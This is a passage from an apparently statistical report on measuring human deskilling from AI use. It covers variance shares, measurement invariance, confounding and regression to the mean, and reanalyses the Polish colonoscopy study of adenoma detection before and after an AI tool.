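Squaring also makes modest effects look tiny. When d is small, halving it divides R² by about four. A d of 0.8 corresponds to an R² of 0.138, a d of 0.4 to 0.038 and a d of 0.2 to 0.010. If AI users scored two standard deviations below everyone else, a gap of 8 faults on the fault-finding test, half of the variance would still be unexplained.

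In the reading experiment, people who had lost the assistant failed to solve 24% of the final problems, more than double the 11% for people who had worked alone, even though a U of 0.958 seems to leave little room for harm. Similarly, AI access accounts for only 12% of the variance in the programmers' quiz scores, but if scores follow a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen programmer from the group without AI would outscore a randomly chosen one from the AI group about 70% of the time.

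A medical trial offers the best-known example. In the Physicians' Health Study, whose first results appeared in 1988, about 22,000 American doctors took either aspirin or a placebo for several years. Heart attacks were much rarer in the aspirin group:

| | Doctors | Heart attacks | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin | 11,037 | 104 | 0.94% |
| Placebo | 11,034 | 189 | 1.71% |

Aspirin cut the risk by 45%. If we score each doctor 1 for a heart attack and 0 otherwise, the group means are 0.0094 with aspirin and 0.0171 without, a difference of 0.0077. The groups are nearly equal in size, so the variance between them is 0.25 × 0.0077², or about 0.000015. Of all the doctors, 1.33% had a heart attack, so the total variance is 0.0133 × 0.9867, or about 0.0131. Dividing the between-group variance by the total gives an R² of 0.0011, so aspirin explained about 0.1% of the variance in heart attacks,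 and U was 0.999.

The share is so small because most doctors in both groups had no heart attack, and knowing which pill a doctor took does little to help predict whether that doctor had one. Nearly all the variance is among doctors who took the same pill. The small share does not make the 85 fewer heart attacks in the aspirin group unimportant.

Oversight often involves rare failures too. Suppose radiologists with little AI experience miss 1% of dangerous bleeds when reading unmarked scans, and radiologists who have relied on AI for years miss 2%. If each group reads half of the scans, R² is

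0.25 × 0.01² / (0.015 × 0.985) = 0.0017

and U is 0.998. Across 100,000 scans with a bleed, the heavy users would miss 1,000 more patients than the others would. The fewer failures there are to begin with, the less variance even a doubling explains, so U is least sensitive in the professions that can tolerate the fewest mistakes.

A test score averaged over many cases is less random than the outcome of a single scan, so using it would raise R². But U would then depend on how many scans each radiologist reads in the test, which has nothing to do with how much skill they have lost because of AI.

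### The critique by Greenland and colleagues

Epidemiologists argued about this in the 1980s, when many studies reported the effect of a risk factor as a correlation. Sander Greenland, James Schlesselman and Michael Criqui objected in *The Fallacy of Employing Standardized Regression Coefficients and Correlations as Measures of Effect* (1986). When there is only one factor, the square of its correlation r with the outcome is the variance share R², so their objection applies to U as well. The correlation can be written as

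r = b × s_x / s_y

Here b is the change in the outcome associated with one more unit of exposure, and s_x and s_y are the standard deviations of exposure and outcome. If the study is free of confounding, b is the effect of the exposure. The two standard deviations depend on who is in the study and how the researchers chose them. Greenland and colleagues therefore argued that studies can find the same effect but report different correlations, or find different effects but report the same correlation.

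In a randomized trial, the researchers set s_x when they decide how many people get the assistant. Shen and Tamkin gave it to half of their 52 programmers. If they had given it to 47 and found the same effect, R² would have been about 0.045 instead of 0.120. The U of 0.880 is therefore partly a result of their sensible decision to split the group evenly, and it does not estimate the U of any real workforce.

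The spread of scores, s_y, matters just as much, as it did for the Boston consultants. AI lowered scores by about 15 percentage points on the programming quiz and 13 points in the reading experiment, but R² is almost three times as large for the quiz, where scores varied less. The reading test had only three questions, so luck probably made its scores vary more.

Experiments with almost the same R² can also differ in the size of their effects. R² is 0.009 for the school exam and 0.010 for the second fraction experiment, but GPT Base reduced the average exam score by 17%, while the fraction solvers who had used AI got 8% fewer problems right than those who had not.

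The standardized difference d avoids half of the criticism because it does not depend on how many people used AI, but it still depends on how much people's scores vary. Greenland and colleagues preferred to report effects in units with a practical meaning, which for oversight might be missed bleeds per 1,000 scans or undetected faults per review. However, there is no obvious way to compare a missed bleed with an undetected fault. U does not solve this problem, although the prospect of such comparisons was part of its appeal. The figures for the quiz and the reading test show that putting two results on a scale from 0 to 1 does not make them comparable.

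The usual defense of variance shares is that they are useful for comparing several predictors within one fixed sample. Everyone in the sample takes the same test, so s_y is the same for every predictor, and a larger share means a better prediction of who will score high or low. The school experiment can serve as an example. Bastani and colleagues found that each additional 0.1 in a student's previous average grade, on a scale from 0 to 1, went with an exam score about 0.13 higher. Previous grades had a standard deviation of 0.11, which corresponds to 0.147 on the exam. Their share of the variance is therefore roughly

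0.147² / 0.277² = 0.28

compared with 0.009 for having used GPT Base. (This ignores any overlap between previous grades and the other factors in the analysis.) A teacher who wanted to know which students were likely to fail would learn about 30 times as much, in terms of variance, from last year's grades as from knowing who had practised with GPT Base. For that purpose the comparison is fair, and a difference in average scores would not have provided it.

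Even this ranking holds only for the sample. The main analysis left out the honors classes. If the school had also left out its weakest students, so that previous grades varied half as much, the share for previous grades would have dropped from 28% to about 9%. Each additional 0.1 in the average grade would still have been associated with the same improvement on the exam.

The school also cannot use the ranking to decide what to change. It cannot alter the grades its students earned last year, but it can replace GPT Base with GPT Tutor. In this experiment, students with GPT Tutor scored 3 to 5 points out of 100 higher on the exam than students with GPT Base, depending on whether one adjusts for previous grades and the other factors.

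## Whether the test still measures the same skill

In the randomized trials, participants were randomly assigned to work with or without AI, and the groups then took the same test under similar conditions. A monitoring program would compare people whose working habits have differed for years, and this year's scores with scores from before those habits formed. In that time, programmers may see the test questions online or forget how to use the plain editor in which they take the test. Their scores and U could then change even if they were still as good at finding faults.

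A test has *measurement invariance* if it relates to the underlying skill in the same way across groups and over time. *Beyond Scalar Invariance* (Sočan, 2026) states the complete definition, that among people with the same skill, the distribution of scores does not depend on their group.

### A model of a test score

Nobody can observe skill directly, so psychologists infer it from scores with a simple model:

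score = intercept + loading × skill + error

Skill has no natural zero, so researchers usually set zero at the average skill of one group. The *intercept* is then the expected score of an average member of that group. The *loading* is the number of points one more unit of skill adds. The *error* is whatever else raises or lowers a particular score, such as a lucky guess or a bad night's sleep.

Suppose the fault-finding test has an intercept of 12 and a loading of 4. A programmer whose skill is one unit above average should find 16 faults. If the programmer finds 15, the error is −1.

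In practice, each question or *item* has its own intercept, loading and error. If all the items measure one skill and their errors are unrelated, the variance of the total score has two sources, as Sočan shows:

variance of total score = variance of skill × (sum of loadings)² + sum of error variances

A test's *reliability* is the fraction of the variance in its scores that comes from skill. A reliability of 0.8 means that a fifth of that variance is error.

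### What each level of invariance permits

*Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, an evaluation of a health questionnaire, describes the usual way to check invariance. Researchers fit a series of models to the groups' answers, and each model forces more of the intercepts and loadings to be equal across groups. If a model fits much worse once it forces the loadings to be equal, for example, the loadings probably differ. There are four levels, and each adds a condition to the one above it:

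| Level | What must be equal across groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items measure which skill | Only the structure of the test |
| Metric | Loadings | How much the skill varies within each group |
| Scalar | Intercepts | Average skill |
| Strict | Error variances | Variance shares of raw scores |

Configural invariance would fail if finding logical errors and finding security holes were a single skill among programmers who work alone but two separate skills among those who leave security to AI. A total score would then measure one skill in the first group and a mix of two in the second.

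Unequal loadings distort comparisons by an amount that depends on skill. Suppose one more unit of skill adds 1 point for people who don't use AI and half a point for people who do, and the intercepts are equal. An AI user and a non-user of average skill then get the same score. The AI user scores a point less if both are two units above average, and a point more if both are two units below. The gap between the groups' average scores therefore doesn't show how far apart their skills are.

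Equal loadings and intercepts are enough for comparing means, because a gap in average scores then reflects a gap in average skill. A variance share also has the error variance in its denominator, so comparing U between years or professions requires equal error variances as well.

### How error and intercepts change the share

Suppose half of a profession uses AI and the users' average skill is 0.5 lower. Skill has a variance of 1 within each group, and the loading is 1. The variance between the groups is 0.25 × 0.5² = 0.0625. The variance share of AI use then depends on how much error the scores contain:

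error variance 0.25: R² = 0.0625 / (0.0625 + 1 + 0.25) = 0.048

error variance 1: R² = 0.0625 / (0.0625 + 1 + 1) = 0.030

The share drops from 4.8% to 3.0% and U rises from 0.952 to 0.970, even though nobody's skill has changed. A program could cause this by shortening its test. If the score is an average over equally good items, the error variance is inversely proportional to the number of items, so cutting the test from 20 items to 5 raises the error variance from 0.25 to 1. The gap between the average scores would still be 0.5, but estimates of it would be less precise.

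Halving the loading has the same effect on the share as quadrupling the error variance. With a loading of 0.5 and an error variance of 0.25, the share is again 3.0%. The loading could fall like this if the items became so easy that extra skill hardly improved anyone's score.

There is a correction for error. When loadings and intercepts are equal across the groups,

R² of scores = R² of skill × reliability

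With both groups pooled, the longer test has a reliability of 0.81 and the shorter one 0.52. Dividing 0.048 by 0.81, or 0.030 by 0.52, gives about 0.06, which is the share of the variance in skill itself. A program could publish this corrected share as long as it estimated the reliability anew each time.

No such correction helps if the intercepts differ. Suppose AI users are exactly as skilled as everyone else, but something about the test lowers their scores by 0.5. With an error variance of 0.25, the share is again 4.8%. None of it reflects a loss of skill, yet it equals the share that a real loss of 0.5 produced. Publishing the means next to U would not reveal the mistake, because the AI users' mean is also 0.5 too low. If the intercept were instead 0.5 higher for AI users, it would cancel a real loss of 0.5 and raise U to 1.

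On a test that scores each fault as found or missed, even comparing averages requires stricter conditions. *Does strict invariance matter* (Tse, Lai and Zhang, 2023) explains that scalar invariance is not enough for comparing average skill on such tests, and that comparing observed averages requires strict invariance. Suppose a programmer finds a fault whenever skill plus error exceeds the fault's difficulty, and an easy fault has a difficulty one unit below average skill. If skill and error follow bell curves and skill has a variance of 1, 81% of programmers find the fault when the error variance is 0.25, but only 76% do when it is 1. On a test of 20 such faults, that increase in error variance would lower the average by about one fault without any loss of skill. For hard faults, more error would raise the average.

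Decisions about individuals are harder still. A hospital might want to offer extra practice to every radiologist who scores below some limit. Sočan shows that people from different groups who have the same total score can be expected to have the same skill only if the groups also have equal average skill and equal reliability. A high score is partly luck, so the best estimate of a person's skill lies somewhere between the score and the average of the person's group. With equal reliability in both groups, the difference between two people with the same score is

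difference in expected skill = gap in average skill × (1 − reliability)

In the example with an error variance of 0.25, the reliability within each group is 0.8, so an AI user's expected skill is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 lower than that of a non-user with the same score. With an error variance of 1, the difference is 0.25. A reliable test keeps this difference small, which is one more reason not to shorten the test to save money.

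### How AI can change the meaning of a score

Test questions can leak into AI training data when someone who has taken a fault-finding test posts the faults online. An assistant can then explain those faults to anyone who asks about similar code. As a result, 80% of reviewers may now recognize a fault that half used to find. Psychologists call such a change in an item's intercept or loading over time *item drift*. If mainly AI users have seen the faults before, drift raises their scores and hides a loss of skill. The loading may also fall, because remembering an answer takes less skill than working it out.

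People may also use AI secretly during the test, as some participants in the Argentine experiment apparently did. Suppose AI users have lost 0.5 points of unaided skill, but a quarter of them secretly consult an assistant that adds 2 points to their scores. This raises the group's average by 0.5 points, which hides the loss. If a better assistant adds 4 points, secret use by only an eighth of them hides the same loss. Supervised tests prevent most of this, but scores will drop in the year a program switches from online to supervised testing, even if no one has become less skilled.

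Tests without AI can put AI users at a different kind of disadvantage. A programmer who has spent three years describing changes to an agent in plain English may work slowly in a bare editor because they have forgotten the commands, and run out of time before reaching the last faults. This lowers the intercept for AI users, as in the example of the false share. A practice session before the test would reduce the effect.

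Whether to remove such an effect depends on whether people will need the skill without warning. If radiologists may have to read unmarked scans at once, the test should also detect the difficulty caused by being unused to them, which a long practice session would hide.

The work also changes. A test from 2022 might contain mistakes typical of human programmers, such as mistyped variable names. Reviewers of AI-written code may need to notice that tidy, well-documented code solves the wrong problem. They could get worse at finding mistyped names without getting worse at checking AI output, or the reverse. A testing program can compare scores over time if it keeps its old items, but those items may become less relevant to oversight each year. If it replaces them all, new scores can't be compared with earlier ones.

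### Job requirements and people's skills

One apparent way around these problems is to use existing data on job skills. *Becoming The Man Without Qualities* (Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi, 2026) examines how the requirements of US occupations changed between 2011 and 2025. It uses O*NET, a database of worker surveys covering roughly 120 abilities, skills and areas of knowledge per occupation. For each one, O*NET gives a score for its importance in the job and another for the proficiency the job requires. The researchers multiplied the two scores.

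They then estimated how exposed each capability is to AI, using two measures that run from 0 to 1. One is based on the results of leading AI models on 383 benchmarks, which they matched to capabilities by comparing written descriptions. The other is based on the number of publications about AI that relate to each capability.

| Comparison | Change in requirements per 0.25 more exposure, by benchmarks | By publications |
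|---|---|---|
| Capabilities within the same occupation | +0.5 percentage points | +0.44 percentage points |
| Whole occupations | −3.5 percentage points | −6.5 percentage points |

Cantarella and colleagues conclude that jobs are becoming more specialized, requiring more of the capabilities that AI affects most but a narrower range overall. The evidence that jobs require more of these capabilities is fragile. When they looked only at the required level and not at importance, the estimate based on benchmarks fell by more than half and the one based on publications was no longer distinguishable from zero. The benchmark results also date from 2023 to 2025, so most of the 14-year change in requirements happened before the AI progress that is supposed to explain it. The two measures of exposure have a correlation of only 0.24 across capabilities, and the one based on publications ranks physical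 stamina as the most exposed.

O*NET rates the judgment a job requires, not the judgment its workers have, so better measures of exposure would not turn these figures into evidence about what workers can do. Suppose the level of judgment required for a reviewing job rises from 4 to 5 while the workers' own judgment falls from 4.5 to 4. O*NET would record an increase. If AI took over part of the job instead, the required level might fall while everyone kept their skill. A variance share calculated from O*NET scores would describe differences between jobs, so neither a high nor a low U would indicate how well people could check AI output.

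Data on requirements can still help in choosing what to test. For oversight, the gap between what a job requires and what its holders can do matters more than either quantity alone, and in this example it has grown from zero to a full unit. Cantarella and colleagues found little or no increase, or even a decrease, in requirements for critical thinking and for judgment and decision-making where exposure was higher, using the publication-based measure. Their results with the benchmark-based measure did not fully confirm this. If employers ask for less judgment just as AI produces more work to check, a test that follows job descriptions too closely could drop the items most important for oversight.

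O*NET's figures, like surveys that ask people how skilled they are, also depend on people's judgments, and the standard behind those judgments can change, which psychologists call *response shift*. A radiologist who rated herself 8 out of 10 for finding small bleeds may give herself a 6 after a year with a tool that finds smaller ones, even though she reads scans as well as before. Another may count what he achieves with the tool and raise his rating from 7 to 8 while his unaided skill falls. If everybody's standard moves by the same amount, the average rating changes but U does not. If only AI users' standards move, the ratings can show a false gap between users and non-users or hide a real one.

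Such errors seem likely, because students in the Turkish school experiment misjudged how much they had learned with AI. One remedy is to ask people to rate their current skill and their skill a year ago in the same sitting, so that they apply one standard to both. But the rating of past skill then depends on memory, which is unreliable.

### Invariance and the generational rise in IQ scores

Psychologists have already had to ask whether a long-term change in scores reflected a change in ability, because IQ scores rose across generations for much of the twentieth century. If ability rose and the tests stayed invariant, the score on each part of a test should have risen in proportion to that part's loading. For example, if three parts have loadings of 1, 0.8 and 0.5 and ability rises by 0.5, their scores should rise by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25. If the third part instead gains a full point, the rise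 in ability explains only a quarter of that gain. The other 0.75 is a rise in the part's intercept, which means that people of the same ability now score higher on it.

Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time*, checked whether five intelligence tests measured the same abilities in the same way across generations. They analyzed new data from Dutch adults tested in 1967 and 1999, a Dutch aptitude test given in 1984 and 1995, and a Dutch children's test given in 1982 and 1993. They also reanalyzed published results from two other research teams. They concluded that invariance across generations was "untenable". On some but not all subtests, people from different generations with the same ability had different expected scores, and the difference was the same at every level of ability (uniform bias).

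Part of the rise could still reflect a real gain in ability, but the change in total scores is not a reliable measure of that gain. Scores might also have risen because people became more used to abstract puzzles or more willing to guess. Two of the Dutch comparisons covered only 11 years, and many programmers have changed how they work in far less time. It would be unwise to assume that a test of fault-finding stays invariant over a decade of AI use when professionally developed intelligence tests did not.

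### Anchor items and partial invariance

Test designers can replace some items and still compare scores with earlier years if they keep *anchor items*, whose intercepts and loadings they assume have not changed. Suppose reviewers find 60% of the faults in one year's test and only 50% of the new faults in a test two years later, and both tests include the same five anchor faults. If reviewers found 60% of the anchors both times, the new faults are probably harder. If their score on the anchors also fell from 60% to 50%, they have probably lost skill.

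The anchors have to stay secret, and each reuse increases the risk of a leak. They also have to stay relevant, so a fault that no longer occurs in real code makes a poor anchor even if nobody has published it.

With *partial invariance*, researchers require only some items to have equal intercepts and loadings across groups, let the others differ, and estimate the gap in skill from the equal items. *Parent-Adolescent Discrepancies in Perceiving Parental Psychological Control and Autonomy Support* cites advice that two items with equal intercepts per trait can be enough. It also mentions a simulation in which researchers could draw unbiased conclusions with up to 80% of the items not invariant.

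In a simulation, however, the researchers know which items they have altered. In real data, they have to guess. Suppose the fault-finding test contains four faults of each of five kinds, and programmers find these numbers on average:

| Kind of fault | Light AI users | Heavy AI users |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong units | 3 | 3 |
| Missing checks on input | 3 | 3 |
| Mistyped names | 3 | 3 |
| Miscounted loops | 3 | 3 |
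| Timing errors | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 13 |

An analyst who relies on partial invariance might treat the timing errors as biased items, let their intercepts differ, and report that the two groups are equally skilled. That would be correct if the test displayed the timing errors in a debugging program that heavy users no longer knew how to operate. But if heavy users have let AI handle everything to do with timing and lost the ability to check it, the analyst has removed the only evidence of that loss. Statistics alone cannot distinguish the two cases because the scores are the same in both, but showing the same timing errors in a format that both groups know well could distinguish them.

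Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and accept a wrong comparison because the test passes the usual invariance checks. If heavy users secretly use AI or try less hard on every item, all their item scores may shift together, as they would if their skill had changed. The checks detect items that behave differently from the rest, and they can miss a bias that affects all items in proportion to their loadings.

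### Whether full invariance is necessary

Most of the literature, including Tse et al., treats invariance as a prerequisite for valid comparisons between groups, because without it a difference in scores may come from a difference in skill, in how the test works, or both.

Some psychometricians think this overstates the case, because an average gap can be meaningful even when the gap varies from item to item, just as a drug's average effect is meaningful even when patients respond differently. In the example above, heavy users find two fewer of these 20 faults, and an employer whose code contains similar faults would want to know that. Dropping the timing errors, which the test's designers included on purpose, would change what the test measures.

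The critics also point out that full invariance almost never holds in practice, and that the methods for handling this rest on assumptions that are hard to check. Partial invariance assumes that a few items differ a lot and the rest hardly at all. Other methods assume that most items differ a little, in both directions. With a short test, the data rarely show which assumption is true, and the estimated gap depends on which method researchers choose. With more than two groups, partial invariance can also lead researchers to compare each pair on different items. A program might compare 2026 with 2028 mainly on wrong units and miscounted loops, compare 2028 with 2030 mainly on missing checks and mistyped names, and present the results as a single trend.

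Defenders can answer that an average over all 20 faults is informative only if all 20 belong in it. If four faults had leaked, anyone who had seen them would have a higher average, and no employer would want to count that as skill. The critics accept that researchers must establish that the items are equivalent, but they want this done on other grounds rather than decided by a statistical test. Other methodologists have pointed out that even a skill test that passes the invariance check may measure different concepts in different groups, so invariance does not guarantee a valid comparison either.

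Bratt, in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, argues that invariance is valuable but not strictly necessary for every comparison. Bratt used European Social Survey data on social and political trust, covering 39 countries and 546,954 respondents on 11 occasions. At the country level, simple combined scores were practically indistinguishable from those from a model that allows small departures from invariance.

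For monitoring skill, this supports publishing the plain average for each kind of fault in a fixed set and investigating any kind on which AI users fall behind. It offers much less support for U. Bratt compared averages over many respondents, in which individual errors largely cancel out, but those errors add to the variance between individuals, which U uses. A program would therefore still need to know the reliability of its test in each year before it could interpret a change in U.

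## Confounding when people choose or are given AI over time

Even when a test works the same way for everyone, it may not show why AI users and non-users score differently. The randomized trials gave assistants to people chosen at random. At work, people choose AI or their employer gives it to them, often for reasons connected with their skill. The share of variance attributed to AI in such data includes any difference those reasons produce.

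Usami (2022), in *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations*, defines a confounder as a variable that affects the outcome and also affects the supposed cause or varies with it. Confounders that change from month to month, such as workload, are much harder to remove than those that stay the same throughout a career, such as schooling.

### Who adopts AI first

Researchers often draw causal diagrams, in which an arrow means that one thing affects another:

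earlier skill → AI use

earlier skill → later skill

AI use → later skill

If weaker programmers adopt AI first, the first two arrows are enough to produce a gap in later skill. In the simplest case,

gap between users and non-users = gap before anyone used AI + effect of AI

The table gives U when half of a group uses AI and scores have standard deviation σ within each half.

| Users' skill before AI | Effect of AI | Gap now | U |
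|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ lower | None | −0.5σ | 0.941 |
| 0.5σ lower | −0.5σ | −1σ | 0.800 |
| 0.5σ higher | −0.5σ | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5σ lower | +0.5σ | 0 | 1 |

So U falls too far when weaker people are the first to adopt a harmful tool, and stays too high when stronger people are. *Differentiation under pressure*, a 2026 study of graduate students, gives some reason to expect the first pattern. It observes that most research treats weak critical thinking as a consequence of depending on AI, and proposes that critical thinking also helps determine what kind of dependence a student develops. The second pattern could arise if an employer gives a new tool to its best people first.

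Workload can mislead in a similar way:

workload → AI use

workload → skill

Suppose a company has 100 busy reviewers, 80 of whom use AI, and 100 less busy ones, 20 of whom do. Without AI, the busy reviewers would find 10 faults on average, because they are tired and have no time to practise, and the less busy ones would find 14. Using AI makes each user find 1 fewer fault. The users then average 9.8 faults and the non-users 13.2, a gap of 3.4. If scores have a variance of 4 among reviewers with the same workload and AI use, U is 0.69. If half of the busy reviewers and half of the less busy ones had used AI instead, the gap would have been 1 fault and U would have been 0.97.

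### Who stays in the study

A program that follows the same people over time will lose some of them. Dropping out distorts the comparison if it depends on both AI use and skill:

AI use → staying in the study ← skill

U can change when some people skip the test, even if nobody's skill changes. After two years, the four heavy AI users in the earlier example scored 6, 6, 10 and 10 without AI, and the four light users scored 10, 10, 14 and 14. U is 0.5 when all eight programmers take the test. It rises to 0.75 if the two weakest heavy users refuse because the test might embarrass them, and falls to 0.25 if the two weakest light users drop out instead.

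A small survey of AI users in Germany illustrates the difficulty. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, questioned students and academic staff at the Deggendorf Institute of Technology three times over about six months. Participation was voluntary, and the three waves had 21, 36 and 23 participants. At least 15 of the people in the second wave must have been new, and at least 13 of the 36 did not take part in the third.

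The make-up of the sample also changed. Students rose from 43% of the first wave to 61% of the third, and the share of women went from 48% to 33% to 61%. Daily use of AI rose from 52% to 96%, but some of that increase could reflect who answered rather than a change in habits. By the third wave, only one of the 23 respondents was not a daily user, so a U based on daily use would have depended on that one person.

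The survey also included four mathematical problems. Accuracy was 95% on the easiest and 48% on the hardest, but this difference between problems does not show a decline over time. Participants could use ChatGPT, so the answers do not measure unaided skill. Those who used it also reported whether they thought the solution was correct and whether they could prove it. On the hardest problem, belief in the solution exceeded accuracy by 34.6 percentage points, but the two figures may describe partly different people because only ChatGPT users gave these ratings.

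Hümmer and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on self-reports to measure people's ability to verify answers, and that they cannot draw causal conclusions without a comparison group. They suggest that future studies plant errors in AI solutions and see whether people find them. This would directly measure a skill people need to oversee AI. A decline in people's confidence that they can prove an answer might mean only that they have become more realistic.

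### When repeated tests teach the test

People who stay in a study get better at taking its test. If everyone gains the same amount from practice, U does not change, but the rising average can hide a loss. If the groups have had different amounts of practice, U changes too. Suppose each earlier test adds 1 fault to a person's score. Light users who joined two years ago are taking their third test, while heavy users who have just joined are taking their first, so practice puts the light users 2 faults ahead. With equal numbers in each group and a standard deviation of 4 within each, U is 0.941, although the groups are equally skilled.

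One would like to estimate the effect of practice and subtract it. In a program with annual tests, however,

number of tests taken = current year − year of joining + 1

Once analysts know the current year and the year a person joined, the number of tests that person has taken adds no information. They therefore cannot separate trends due to practice, the passing years and changes in recruitment without further assumptions. *Panel Conditioning in Fixed-Effects Models* (2026) shows that the testing and recruitment schedule can make this worse. If a program tests every year but recruits only in even years, everyone takes their second and fourth tests in odd years. An easier test in odd years would then look exactly like a boost on the second and fourth attempts.

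Recruiting a new random sample every year helps. If each sample represents the same profession, new and returning participants tested in the same year should differ only because the returning participants have had practice with the test and some of their original group have dropped out.

### Extreme scores that drift back

A score is partly luck, so people with very low scores on one test tend to do better on the next. Psychologists call this *regression to the mean*. If nobody's skill changes and both tests have the same mean and reliability,

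expected second score = mean + reliability × (first score − mean)

If the mean is 12 faults and the test's reliability is 0.8, a programmer who found 4 faults the first time should find 5.6 the second time.

Suppose a company gives AI to the lower-scoring half of its programmers, and AI has no effect on their skill. If scores follow a bell curve, U is 0.36 on the test the company used to choose them and 0.59 on the next test, because the luck that affected who got AI doesn't carry over. The users' average also rises, so AI appears to have improved their skill. If the company had given AI to the higher-scoring half, U would have risen by the same amount, but the users' average would have fallen and AI would have appeared to harm their skill.

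*Regression To The Mean Fallacies*, an annotated guide to the literature, lists two problems with adjusting for earlier scores to remove confounding. In *residual confounding*, adjusting for a noisy measure of a confounder removes only part of its influence. In *Lord's paradox*, two sensible analyses of the same scores give conflicting results.

Suppose AI has no effect, but users' skill was 0.5 lower than non-users' from the start, and reliability within each group is 0.8. Comparing the average change in each group's scores correctly gives an effect of zero. Comparing users and non-users who had the same first score gives a false loss of 0.1, the same gap in expected skill as in the earlier example. But if the company had assigned AI based on the first scores, adjusting for those scores would be right, and comparing changes would count regression to the mean as an effect of AI. Analysts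 therefore need to know how people came to use AI before choosing a method.

### Age, calendar year and birth cohort

Three clocks run during any long study. People get older, the world changes from year to year, and each generation arrives with a different education. These are not independent, since

age = calendar year − birth year

Suppose AI lowers everyone's score by 0.3 faults per calendar year. The scores would be the same if AI had no effect, each year of aging lowered a person's score by 0.3 faults, and people born in each successive year started 0.3 faults lower than those born the year before. In general, adding any number to the yearly effects of age and birth year and subtracting it from the yearly effect of calendar time changes no predicted score. *Thinking Clearly About Age, Period, and Cohort Effects* emphasizes that neither following the same people over time nor collecting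 more data solves this problem.

Confounding can bias U in either direction, depending on which trend coincides with AI use. If young programmers use AI most and find fewer faults because they are inexperienced, U is too low. If they score higher for some other reason, their advantage can offset a loss from AI and raise U. Pooling several years in which AI use spreads creates the same problem, since worsening training over those years would lower U and improving training could hide a loss.

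A sudden change is easier to explain than a steady trend. If scores in every age group drop in the year an AI tool arrives, aging and generational change are unlikely explanations, but other things may also have changed that year.

### The fall in detection at four Polish centers

Confounding is the main issue with the best-known field study of deskilling. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined colonoscopies at four centers in Poland. Doctors use colonoscopy to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the fraction of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and higher rates are associated with fewer later cancers.

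The centers introduced an AI tool for spotting such growths in late 2021. From then on, the tool switched on or off automatically according to the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after, leaving out the first 100 procedures at each center after the tool arrived. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Subtracting the earlier counts from each center's total gives the later ones:

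| Center | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 |
| All | 226 of 795 (28.4%) | 145 of 648 (22.4%) | −6.0 |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall change is −10.5 to −1.6 points. The odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower in the later period, after adjustment for patients' age, sex and symptoms.

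Detection fell by about a fifth. The corresponding variance share follows from the same calculation as in the aspirin trial:

variance between periods = (795/1,443) × (648/1,443) × (0.284 − 0.224)² = 0.0009

total variance = (371/1,443) × (1,072/1,443) = 0.191

R² = 0.0009 / 0.191 = 0.005

The difference between the periods before and after AI arrived therefore explains about 0.5% of the variance in detection, and U is 0.995. This share includes the effects of everything that differed between the two periods, so AI's own share could be smaller. It could also be larger if something else was raising detection at the same time.

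The share is so small partly because the result of a single colonoscopy depends heavily on whether the patient has an adenoma. Averaging over many patients raises the share, as it would for the radiologists' scans. If we treat each center's rate in each period as one score, the period explains 24% of the variance among the eight scores, and U is 0.76.

A share calculated per doctor would probably fall in between. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar measure of detection for each of 13 Norwegian doctors. Before they used AI, their rates had a standard deviation of about 9.3 points. With that spread, a fall of 6 points would explain about 9% of the variance among doctors' rates. The Polish doctors averaged about 42 procedures each before AI and 34 after, compared with 135 for the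 Norwegians before AI. Luck would therefore affect the Polish doctors' rates more, and the share would probably be smaller. A U for "colonoscopy" means little unless one knows whether it refers to procedures, doctors or centers.

### What else changed in Poland

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. Procedures in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterward, including those done with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. Osmani also questioned whether doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits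 instead.

The later group also had more men than the earlier one (45% versus 38%), which should have raised detection. But its patients were slightly younger, and doctors found adenomas in 15% of patients under 60, compared with 36% of older ones. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and age. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some confounding probably remains, and notes that the study lacks data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect detection.

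In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when the AI tool was switched on, which is more than without it but less than the 28.4% they had found before it was introduced. If the tool helps, as many trials suggest, these figures fit more than one explanation. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have been more rushed. The doctors' own skill may also have fallen, as Budzyń and colleagues propose, with the tool making up only part of the loss. They add that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI if the doctors in the comparison group had already lost skill.

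*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that critics also point out that the number of adenomas per colonoscopy did not fall significantly. This is weaker evidence against a loss than it sounds, because the average dropped from 0.54 to 0.43, again by about a fifth, and the confidence interval for the drop (−0.01 to 0.24) only just includes zero. The rate of advanced adenomas, however, was practically unchanged.

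The two centers with the highest rates before AI had the largest falls. Perhaps they had more skill to lose, but Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean could also explain it. Regression to the mean would not by itself explain the overall fall, unless the combined rate of all four centers had been unusually high by chance in the earlier period.

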